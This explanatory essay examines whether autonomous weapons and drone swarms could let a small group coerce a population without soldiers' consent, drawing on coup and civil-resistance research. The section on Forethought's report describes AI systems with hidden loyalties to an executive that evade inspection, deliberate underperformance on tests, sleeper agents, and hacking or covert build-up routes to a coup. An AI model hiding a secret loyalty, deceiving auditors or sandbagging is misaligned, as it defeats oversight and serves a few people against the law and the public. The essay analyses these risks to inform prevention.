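# Drone Swarms, Autonomous Weapons and the Power to Coerce a Population Without Soldiers

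## What are autonomous weapons and drone swarms, and what is the worry about them?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Most public debate about these weapons concerns their use in war, such as whether they can tell a soldier from a farmer and who is responsible when they kill the wrong person. A separate worry is that rulers could use them against their own populations. Rulers have always needed many armed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Machines might obey orders that people would refuse, which would allow a small group that controlled them to force a large population to comply.

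Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that the United States Department of Defense plans to put its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, due to begin operating by October 2027. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The new American command is meant to use large numbers of cheap machines in combat. The worry about domestic power is what else such a force could do and who would control it.

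### Drones, autonomous weapons and swarms

A drone is a vehicle with no crew on board, whether it flies, drives, floats or dives. The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches through its camera from a distance, steers it over a radio or satellite link, and decides when to fire. The operator can refuse an order, just as the pilot of a crewed aircraft can.

An autonomous weapon can attack without a human operator's involvement at that moment. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. The definition includes systems that a person watches and can override, as long as the system would attack if the person did nothing.

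Governments took more than a decade to agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, experts from the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on particular kinds of arms, settled on one. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives it as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and no intervention by its operator. All 128 member states accepted the description, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

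The negotiators were thinking about armed conflict, but some of their choices also matter for a ruler's use of machines at home. In an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair recorded that a system's capabilities are what count, whatever it was built for. A machine that an army bought to guard a border would therefore still fit the description if it were used in a city square. The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen, such as one particular formation, and a class of targets within which the machine chooses. "Anyone out after curfew" is a class, so the machine would choose the individuals under a rule that a person wrote.

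Aurel Sari, the international lawyer who wrote the EJIL:Talk! piece, points out that the description also fits a loose network in which one sensor spots a target, a program elsewhere confirms it and a third device fires. Cameras and databases that nobody thinks of as arms may then be parts of a weapon. A bill before the U.S. Congress uses a broader definition, covering weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets alone. Because of the "or", a drone that only recognises a target and then waits for permission would seem to count. The narrower sense is the useful one for the argument about obedience, because a drone that waits for permission still needs a person willing to give it.

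A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions, so a person commands the group rather than steering each vehicle. A hundred drones that each have their own pilot are not a swarm in this sense.

Swarming and autonomy are separate properties, though people often talk as if they came together. A swarm can fly itself to a place but still need a person to approve every shot, and a single drone can find and attack targets on its own. The two also reduce a ruler's dependence on people in different ways. If a ruler wants 10,000 drones in the air and each needs a pilot, 10,000 people have to go along with the order. If swarming lets one person command 100 drones (this number is the operator ratio), the ruler needs only 100 people and can pick them for their loyalty. Both figures leave out mechanics and technicians, of whom there may be many. With autonomy, those 100 people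 set a task, and none of them has to look at a particular human being and decide to fire.

### How much a person still decides

Writers on the subject usually distinguish three degrees of human involvement:

- **A person approves each attack.** The machine finds a target and waits, much as a banking app holds a payment until the customer presses "confirm". The usual phrase is that a human is "in the loop", and the Pentagon's nearest category is "semi-autonomous". One example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive explained that the operator makes the final call on whether to attack.
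- **A person supervises and can stop the attack.** Cruise control in a car works like this: it holds the speed until the driver brakes. The human is "on the loop". Weapons that defend a base against a volley of incoming missiles often need this arrangement, because nobody could approve each shot in time. Rules that the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012, and has since replaced, allowed it for that purpose, though not for selecting human beings as targets.
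- **A person only sets the task.** A robot lawnmower cuts whatever grows inside its boundary, and its owner may be at work. The human is "out of the loop". The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches an area for enemy radar transmitters and destroys those it finds.

The US Congressional Research Service notes that the American categories of autonomous weapons depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. The Harpy, which is more than thirty years old, therefore arguably counts as fully autonomous, while the far more sophisticated Altius, as its users reportedly run it, does not. According to Just Security, the Altius could carry out a whole mission alone, but the people who build and field it have chosen to limit its autonomy.

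This matters for the worry about domestic power because a government whose drones already have the capability could change settings and orders so that operators no longer approve each attack, without buying new machines. It is not clear that American policy would prevent this. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has pointed out that the United States has no human-in-the-loop requirement, although officials like to cite one (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The U.S. Department of Defense instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

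Even when a person approves each attack, the approval may be a weak check. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that "human in the loop" is becoming a meaningless phrase, because it used to imply that a person had their hands on the controls but increasingly means that someone presses a "go" button with little insight into what the machine is doing or why. Such an operator could still refuse in principle, but people rarely refuse an order when they cannot see what it will do.

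### Defeating an army, seizing a government, coercing a population

Discussions of drones tend to run together three quite different uses of force.

Defeating an army means destroying its units or getting them to give up. Footage from current wars shows drones helping to do this.

Seizing a government can take far less. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how AI might help a small group take power, notes that a few battalions of several hundred soldiers each have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A few battalions would normally lose a fight with the national army, so the plotters need the rest of the army to stay out of it. They also need the people who run the state to accept them.

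Coercing a population means using force, or the threat of it, to make people comply for years. Killing is a poor measure of success because a ruler needs living people who work, pay taxes and stay off the streets. People or machines must find out who disobeyed and reach them. They must also leave alone those who complied, because people have little reason to obey if obedience does not protect them.

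An army can win battles quickly and still struggle to control the population. In 2003, American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years fighting an insurgency in Iraq. So a video of a drone destroying a tank is decent evidence about battles, but very weak evidence about whether machines could keep a city of five million people at work under a government those people hate.

### Coups, self-coups and who might attempt them

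A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state or by a small armed group. Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in a coup in September 1973. In a self-coup, a leader already in office seizes powers that the law withholds. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992, when he shut down Congress with the army's support. He needed soldiers to cooperate, as the leaders of Chile's coup had.

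Forethought sees the biggest risks in heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of the projects that build the most advanced AI. These people would start from very different positions:

- A head of state can already give the armed forces lawful orders, and has a respectable-sounding reason to ask that military machines obey the commander-in-chief. For a self-coup it might be enough that the machines put the leader's order above the law when the two conflict.
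- Senior officers command units directly, but other officers can countermand them or move against them.
- The leader of an AI company has no troops at all. Such a person might, however, shape the software on which an army's machines run, and could in principle give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user.

The worry also extends to private armed groups, from mercenary companies to criminal gangs, because a group far too small to take over a country with rifles might hope to do it with cheap machines. This seems the hardest case to argue, because such a group would face the state's own forces, automated or not, from the start.

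### The argument in four premises

Set out as a chain, the argument runs like this:

1. **Rulers depend on soldiers who can refuse.** An order to fire on a crowd passes through many hands, and if enough soldiers decline, delay or desert, the ruler has to back down or falls. If rulers have nearly always found enough willing people anyway, then machines would remove a check that was never worth much.
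2. **Machines can replace those soldiers.** The premise concerns an automated force, in which machines do most of the work that soldiers and junior officers did. That work includes repairs, supply, searching houses and guarding prisoners as well as shooting. How advanced the machines must be is in dispute. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, along with robots that can fully replace human soldiers, and judged in 2025 that this was far beyond the AI of the time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume much less. Their main concern is that machines make wars politically cheaper to start, which takes no superhuman AI, but they add that machines standing in for troops on the ground threaten representative government unless careful safeguards are in place.
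3. **The resulting force is enough to seize and hold a country.** A force could be large enough to surround a parliament and still be much too small to police the provinces, so evidence about seizing power does not settle the question of holding it.
4. **Nobody else can match or deter it.** Other states, other parts of the same army or ordinary citizens might have comparable machines. Or they might be able to threaten a punishment that outweighs the prize.

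The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less likely than a reader who finds each one plausible might guess. If, for illustration, each premise had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 percent (0.7⁴).

Still, most of these premises can be partly true, and that may be dangerous enough. On the second premise, Forethought argues that an army need not be fully automated to pose a serious risk, because some past coups required only a few battalions. A ruler who once needed 100,000 willing people and now needs 5,000 still depends on others, but 5,000 loyalists are much easier to find, pay and watch. How much each premise matters also depends on who uses the weapons. A private group would rely heavily on the fourth. A president who turns the state's own automated force against the public would rely on it less,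 at least inside the country, because the president may already command the only force there that could match the machines.

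## Why have rulers depended on soldiers who can refuse?

The need for soldiers limits a ruler only if soldiers refuse orders often enough. Many governments have found soldiers willing to fire on crowds.

### Nobody rules alone

Selectorate theory is the best-known attempt to explain whose support a ruler needs. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) sets it out for a general audience. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep, because he falls if its members go over to a rival and he cannot quickly replace them. In return for their support, he gives them private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage, so its selectorate was enormous on paper,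 but the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen kept him in power. In King Leopold's Congo, the winning coalition was the Force Publique, the small armed force that extracted the colony's wealth for him.

The theory also explains why essential supporters stay loyal to a bad ruler. Suppose a challenger needs W supporters to succeed and draws them more or less at random from a selectorate of S people. Anyone who helps the challenger then has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. With 1,000 essential supporters and a selectorate of five million, that chance is one in 5,000, so a supporter who defects will probably lose their place. In a junta where eight officers out of twelve must agree, the chance is two in three. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate the theory's prediction that small coalitions drawn from large selectorates tend to be loyal, while coalitions in juntas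 and monarchies, where both groups are small, are much less so.

Bueno de Mesquita said in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022) that rulers have an advantage over rivals, who can offer supporters a fortune today but cannot credibly promise to keep paying them. However, he said, supporters whom the ruler keeps overpaying may suspect that a purge is coming and plot a coup to pre-empt it.

Critics doubt that the theory works well for dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory, argues that the two central concepts are hard to apply where no formal institutions govern who takes power. It also argues that the theory's measures of the two groups are flawed, which casts doubt on the findings about how long rulers survive. Someone could therefore accept that Saddam needed the Republican Guard without trusting any estimate of his coalition's size.

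Another limit of the theory matters more for the argument about machines. The theory is about people whose individual support counts, which in an army mostly means commanders and elite units. A ruler can replace any one conscript in a riot line, so ordinary soldiers have power over the ruler only if many refuse at about the same time.

### Guards who can remove the ruler

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

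McMahon and Slantchev think that the usual statement of the dilemma leaves something out. Their model has a ruler and a general. If the general stays loyal he keeps a benefit *b*, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1. A coup costs him *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Either way, whoever commands the army must then defeat some threat from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion, and the general manages this with probability *q*. Loyalty is therefore worth *qb* to him and a coup is worth *qp* − *c*, so he attempts a coup only if

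*q*(*p* − *b*) > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.7, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. Against a weak threat (*q* = 0.9), the left side comes to 0.27, and he attempts the coup. Against a severe one (*q* = 0.3), it comes to 0.09, and he stays loyal because there is little point in seizing a government that will probably fall. A ruler who knows how bad the threat is can therefore give the army enough to meet it without inviting a coup. This is harder when the generals know more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler funds an army to meet a large threat and the threat turns out to be small, the army can seize the government with less risk of the government then falling to that threat.

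Recent events in Niger fit the simple model rather badly. Powell and Thyne, political scientists who keep the most widely used list of coups, tentatively entered an attempt there on 29 August 2026, against a military government that had taken power in 2023. According to *Niger’s Failed Coup Reveals Junta Vulnerabilities* (2026), jihadist violence had worsened under the junta, with close to 2,000 military casualties in 2025, and its failure to provide security may have frustrated the soldiers who had helped bring it to power. Under the model, a worsening threat should have made them more loyal. Perhaps the model fits generals, who would inherit the war, better than it fits the junior officers and frontline troops who were already dying in it.

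An army can also be disloyal by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear this from competent armies more than they fear coups, because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. A competent army is reliably loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top of the regime. This is the closest the theory of coups comes to addressing refusal, and it suggests that soldiers' consciences may matter less than what their commanders expect to happen after the ruler has gone.

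### Why a few battalions can be enough

Plotters with a few battalions need the rest of the army to stay out of the way, and Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why it often does. The book draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, according to his Naval War College staff profile (*Naunihal Singh*). As Orbach (2017) summarizes the argument in a review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, soldiers on both sides avoid heavy fighting because they belong to the same country and would rather govern it than destroy it. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took; they joined the side they expected to win.

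This makes a coup what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what the others seem likely to do. Suppose an officer gets 1 for being on the winning side, 0 for being on the losing side, and a bonus of 0.1 for backing the government because he prefers it. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining it is worth *p* to him and staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*) + 0.1, so he joins once *p* passes 0.55. His preference raises the threshold by five percentage points, whereas a convincing radio broadcast might raise his estimate of *p* by fifty.

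In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on risks from AI, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, described how a plotter with a tenth of the army could take power. The plotter would lose to a majority whose members all knew that they agreed with one another. To prevent that, the plotter could seize the obvious buildings, frighten key commanders into silence and announce on the radio that the army is behind the new government. Officers who oppose the coup cannot safely ask who agrees with them, so when they hear nobody objecting, they stand aside.

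Orbach agrees with Singh that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, since generals have the connections to make the result look settled. But he disputes Singh's conclusion that ideology and civilians hardly matter, pointing out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and offering counterexamples from elsewhere. In Tokyo in February 1936, some officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom the rebels themselves regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, in line with Singh's theory. President Erdoğan replied through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

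The refusal of a few units rarely decides a coup unless others hear of it and conclude that the plotters are losing.

### How often coups are tried, and how often they work

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) count only overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They call an attempt successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of August 1991 therefore counts as a failure, because it removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Their first list had 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12.

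Later updates give similar figures. *coups and regimes*, a statistical study that uses the same data, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes from 1950 to 2023. That period includes more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), so there was about one attempt for every 25 country-years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) also puts the total since 1950 at more than 490. Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions to the data, so all these figures may change. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which starts in 1945 and uses broader categories, lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

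Coups have been rare in rich democracies but common elsewhere. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's finding that 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 percent in Latin America had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000.

The success rate doesn't give the odds for everyone who wants to seize power, because plotters who expect to lose mostly don't try, and Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never reached the open. They also struck more than 50 self-coups from their list of candidates, so the standard numbers don't cover self-coups.

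### When the order is to fire on a crowd

Historians of revolution have long treated the army's loyalty as decisive. Katz (2026), in *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*, quotes Crane Brinton's observation that no government has fallen to attackers before losing control of its armed forces or the ability to use them effectively. Brinton's claim is nearly true by definition, since a government that used its army effectively would not have fallen. Comparing campaigns in which soldiers defected with those in which they stayed loyal would give better evidence.

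Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made that comparison in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, published as an article in 2008 and a book in 2011. They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. They classed each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent and recorded whether it achieved its stated goal. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They also recorded whether security forces defected. They counted large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders as defections, but not the individual desertions that happen in any conflict. In the article, defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

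The figure of 46 makes sense only as a ratio of odds from a statistical model. It cannot be a ratio of ordinary probabilities, because just over half of nonviolent campaigns succeeded overall and about half of those successes happened without large defections. It also doesn't show that defection caused the successes. If officers join the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, then a regime's collapse will also cause defections. The influence probably runs both ways, and it is hard to say how much of the association comes from defections helping campaigns succeed.

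Other critics dispute the sample. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), argued that the data omitted many campaigns and counted as nonviolent some in which crowds rioted or threw stones, and that correcting for this shrinks the advantage of nonviolence. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that 8 percent of violent campaigns and fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent ones had succeeded since 2010. One of Chenoweth's explanations is that governments have learned to handle such movements with methods besides shooting, such as dividing them. If so, this check on rulers was already weakening before any army was automated.

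Defection also poses a risk to the people it helps. Katz notes that in many recent democratic revolutions the armed forces joined the opposition and secured its victory, and an army that has done this once knows it can choose governments. Egypt's army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and overthrew his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013.

### Leipzig, Moscow, Cairo and Beijing

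On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, past several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen had stayed at home. There was no open mutiny, but nobody with authority was willing to find out whether the men on duty would shoot. The party leadership in Berlin sent no clear order, local officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and the police pulled back. The Soviet Union, which had used tanks to crush an East German uprising in 1953, kept its troops in their barracks.

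Something similar happened in Moscow in August 1991, when hardliners who had detained Gorbachev planned to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Orbach, following Singh, describes the plotters as much the stronger side. Yeltsin's camp portrayed the plotters as decrepit old men whose officers and soldiers were deserting in great numbers. Much of what it said was false, but it worked because it was believable that soldiers would refuse orders. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and called off the attack at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

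In Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, the police killed hundreds of protesters between them before the armies declined to rescue the presidents. In a famous story, Tunisia's army chief, Rachid Ammar, told President Ben Ali that he would not fire on the people, but it is disputed whether he ever received such an order. Egypt's generals announced on 31 January that they would not use force against the public, and Mubarak resigned eleven days later. This fits Paine's theory well, because the Egyptian army was a strong institution with large business interests and could expect to outlive Mubarak. The generals' restraint did not come from a general unwillingness to see Egyptians shot. In August 2013, after the army had removed Morsi, Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 people in one day while clearing his supporters from a Cairo square.

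Beijing in 1989 is the hardest case for anyone who wants to rely on soldiers' refusal. In May, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, declined to lead his troops into the capital to enforce martial law. Soldiers still moved towards the centre, mostly without using their weapons, and crowds blocked the roads until they withdrew. The leadership replaced Xu, whom a military court later sentenced to five years in prison, and brought in well over 100,000 troops from several regions. On the night of 3 June, the troops advanced again with orders to reach Tiananmen Square. Xu's former army, under other officers, shot its way in from the west. The operation killed at least several hundred people.

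One of the most important commanders in the country refused, ordinary soldiers hesitated, and the delay lasted about two weeks. China's leaders could withstand this because they had so many other units. Suppose a ruler has ten units, needs three to clear a square, and each refuses with a probability of 70 percent regardless of what the others do. The ruler still finds three willing units about 62 percent of the time. If each refuses with a probability of 30 percent, the ruler almost never fails. Refusal becomes a serious obstacle when one refusal makes the next more likely. That was the fear in Moscow. In Beijing the leadership made an example of Xu, kept its orders clear and stopped the refusals from spreading.

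### How rulers tried to escape without machines

Rulers have long understood that ordinary soldiers might sympathise with the crowd or with a rival. The obvious remedy is to find soldiers who won't. Political scientists call such measures coup-proofing, though many of the measures also guard against uprisings.

Some rulers have relied on **foreign troops**, who have no relatives in the crowds they face. Byzantine emperors kept a guard of Scandinavians and later Englishmen, and French kings hired Swiss. The Swiss Guards fought for Louis XVI at the Tuileries palace in Paris in August 1792, and hundreds of them died there, but they were too few to save the monarchy. Bahrain's rulers had more success in 2011. Their security forces came overwhelmingly from the Sunni minority and included many recruits from abroad. Backed by troops from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, they crushed a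 mostly Shia protest movement within weeks of Mubarak's fall.

**Ethnic recruitment** gives guards something to lose if the ruler falls. McMahon and Slantchev describe Saddam filling his security services from his own Sunni Arab minority, who could expect little good from his overthrow. They also describe Milton Obote of Uganda, who trusted fellow northerners more than southerners. But Idi Amin, a general from the north-west, overthrew him in 1971. Obote had been trying to remove Amin from his command, and Amin acted before he could be purged.

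**Parallel forces** make it harder for any one commander to act alone. Saddam's Republican Guard was separate from the regular army, and a plotter in either force had to worry about the other. Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), found that such counterweights make coups more likely to fail. But creating a new one can provoke a coup, because regular officers expect it to weaken them.

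Slave soldiers were perhaps the most thorough attempt to create an army personally loyal to its ruler. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought or captured boys from distant peoples, converted them and trained them as soldiers who had no family or property except through their master. Yet the Turkish guards of the Abbasid caliphs murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861 and installed and removed several of his successors within a decade. Egypt's slave soldiers, the Mamluks, killed their sultan in 1250 and ruled the country themselves for more than 250 years. The Janissaries, whom the Ottoman sultans recruited as boys from Christian families, deposed Osman II in 1622, and he was dead within days.

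Rome's Praetorian Guard, a privileged corps of citizens with no slave origins, behaved in much the same way. In 193 its members killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

Selectorate theory explains fairly well why this kept happening. A guard corps is small and closed, and the next ruler will need it too. In the earlier notation, W is nearly as large as S, so a guardsman who helps kill one emperor has a very good chance of serving the next, probably with a bonus. Cutting the guards off from society made them loyal to one another and removed most of the people who might have stopped them. A ruler who depended on 5,000 guardsmen instead of a large army had fewer people to worry about, but each of them could demand more.

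### How much the check has been worth

Counting refusals probably understates their effect. Nobody records the massacre that a ruler never ordered because the generals looked doubtful, and in Leipzig and Moscow such doubt was the main restraint. But the well-known cases may overstate how often soldiers refuse, because people remember the refusals that helped to bring a government down and pay much less attention to soldiers who obeyed in some provincial town.

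The check also depends heavily on what soldiers believe about the law and about each other. Davidson thinks an American president attempting a self-coup would get little help from the armed forces, because their members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well. That seems right for a blatant seizure of power, but much less certain for an order that looks legal. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that would follow if a senior American commander defied an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home in ways that threatened civil liberties. An officer who isn't sure that refusal is lawful or that others will join in has good reason to obey.

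The first premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than is usually stated. Rulers have always depended on armed people, but for repression they have often needed only a minority of their forces, which competent rulers chose in advance. Refusal has stopped some massacres and ended some regimes, but it has failed about as visibly when the leadership was united and had loyal units in reserve. Even then, rulers had to pay, flatter and watch those units, which could always change their minds. Rulers have given up money or power to keep such units loyal for as long as there have been palace guards, and an automated force that really obeyed would let them stop doing so.

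## How would automated weapons remove the need for soldiers' consent?

Military machines would free a ruler from needing loyal soldiers only if the machines put the ruler's orders above the law, the general staff and the company that wrote their software. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the fullest account of how this could happen in their April 2025 report for Forethought. They describe three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier, which they call risk factors, and four ways someone could use military machines to carry out a coup.

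### Whom the machines would obey

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution it serves. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect military AI to be singularly loyal by default, because many people would press for it to follow the law. They worry about rushed or vague decisions. In one of their scenarios, a country buys robots to replace soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots would carry out some illegal orders.

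Careful officials could leave the same gap, because it is hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each accuse the other of breaking the law. People also may not trust a machine to decide. Forethought points out that existing military AI only follows instructions, while its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If an army removed the operators but kept this kind of software, nobody below the commander would be responsible for checking whether an order was legal.

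If the AI systems controlling an army's weapons had a secret loyalty, people outside the plot wouldn't know there was anything to object to. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the chief executive of a leading AI company. In this scenario, the executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey its leadership, then tells those systems to build successors that secretly serve the executive. Each generation hides the same loyalty in the next, until one of them designs or runs an army's machines. By then, even a thorough inspection by the army might come too late, because a disloyal system could work hard to pass it.

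By 2025, researchers had built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model took too much technical work to go unnoticed. Detection may also improve as fast as concealment. The danger is greatest when auditors have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or can't see its training data.

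The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that can design weapons, break into computers or plan a seizure of power. When Forethought wrote, only three companies had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, and rising costs or a government takeover could further reduce the number of leading companies. Access could also narrow within a company, because security rules would keep most staff away from the most dangerous systems and the company would need fewer staff once AI could do the research. An executive might tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

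### Four routes to a coup

The simplest route to a coup without soldiers' consent is a flawed command structure. An army buys machines that can replace soldiers, the machines obey one leader, and the leader orders a coup. This assumes very capable AI and wide deployment, but some units could remain human, and the leader's AI doesn't have to be better than anyone else's.

The route through secret loyalties requires the same deployment but is technically harder, because the hidden loyalty has to go undetected when the army vets the weapons. This is much easier if one supplier is so far ahead that nobody else is competent to inspect its products.

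Hacking, too, works only against an army that has already automated. The attacker would have to break into many systems at about the same time, disabling some and taking over others. Forethought suggests that AI from a single company might design most of these systems in a hurry and reuse the same software, so that a few flaws would expose most of the force. The attack sounds implausible against a force with hundreds of unrelated designs. The attacker would also need to be far better at hacking than the defenders, who would have AI of their own.

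A secret build-up of force is the only route that works when the army still consists of people, but it also requires the most advanced AI. Building a private army today takes many workers, any of whom could reveal the plan. Forethought assumes AI that could contribute more to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that could also run the factories. A company with a large robot workforce might attempt this, as might a head of state who misused procurement to build a personal guard.

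The flawed command structure seems the most worrying of the four, because it needs the fewest assumptions and nearly every step before the coup could be legal. It would still need the consent of legislators to fund the machines, engineers to train them and officers to accept them. But they would agree once, perhaps years in advance, to a purchase with an ordinary military purpose, whereas soldiers can decide again each time they receive an order, when they can see whom they are supposed to shoot.

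Forethought also describes a coup in which the soldiers are still human. Most officers rely on one AI system for advice, and the plotters hack it to send all of them a message at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as the radio broadcast in Singh's account of coups, but much more effectively. The plotters would still need other officers to stand aside, but they would have a new way to persuade them.

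### An army as a network

Stefan Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains how an army could lose its ability to refuse orders without anyone planning it. He treats an army as a network of people who receive orders, break them into smaller ones and pass them down. The order "Take and hold this island" becomes an instruction to steer a ship to certain coordinates, another to prepare a landing craft, and so on until somebody fires a weapon. A general controls tens of thousands of people only because nearly all of them pass the orders on faithfully.

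A subordinate may question an order that makes no sense on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. Torges regards this slight independence as a safety valve. If someone near the top turns traitor, or an enemy sends false orders, the damage doesn't automatically reach every unit.

Automation is removing people from the bottom of this network first. The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme pairs one crewed aircraft with a handful of autonomous drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated or objected. At a later stage of automation, a person gives a lead drone a task, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and the lead drone works out what each of the others should do, so no person is needed to direct them individually. Torges sees no reason in principle why this should stop at any particular rank. In the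 extreme case, one person at the top commands a network of machines. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast said that the dramatic change with swarms is in command and control more than in the drones themselves.

The order of replacement matters for repression because the lowest ranks face the crowd. In Beijing in 1989, China's leaders had to deal with hesitant soldiers as well as Major General Xu. A half-automated army could still have a general like Xu, but the leadership could dismiss him and give someone else control of his machines without worrying about how his soldiers felt.

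An army can be in danger before it reaches the extreme case. According to Torges, the risk depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force, and that number tends to fall with each person the army removes. Foreign hackers, a plotter inside the army or an AI system with its own aims could exploit this. Commanders have good reason to guard against the hackers and the rogue AI, which threaten their control, but Torges expects them to resist safeguards that would limit what they can order.

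### Twenty units or one controller

Automation can make an order more likely to be carried out by reducing the number of people who must obey it. Suppose an order needs 20 units and fails unless all of them comply. If each unit independently obeys with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If a single controller with the same probability of obeying runs the whole force, the chance rises to 0.9, even though no individual is more likely to obey. With five such controllers, each in charge of four units, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Even this partly automated force would be almost five times as likely to carry out the order as the original 20 units.

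But few real plans need every unit. The table compares a plan that needs all 20 units, a plan that can spare any four of them, and a force with one controller.

| Chance that each person obeys | All 20 units needed | Any 16 of the 20 enough | One controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.006 | 0.50 |

When soldiers are fairly obedient, a ruler who can spare four units is slightly more likely to have an order carried out with 20 human commanders than with one controller. This resembles Beijing, where the leadership had plenty of other units. If half of all commanders would refuse an order, the human force almost never carries it out, while the single controller does so half the time. On these numbers, automation mainly increases a ruler's power to carry out orders that soldiers find outrageous, and adds little for orders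 that most would accept anyway.

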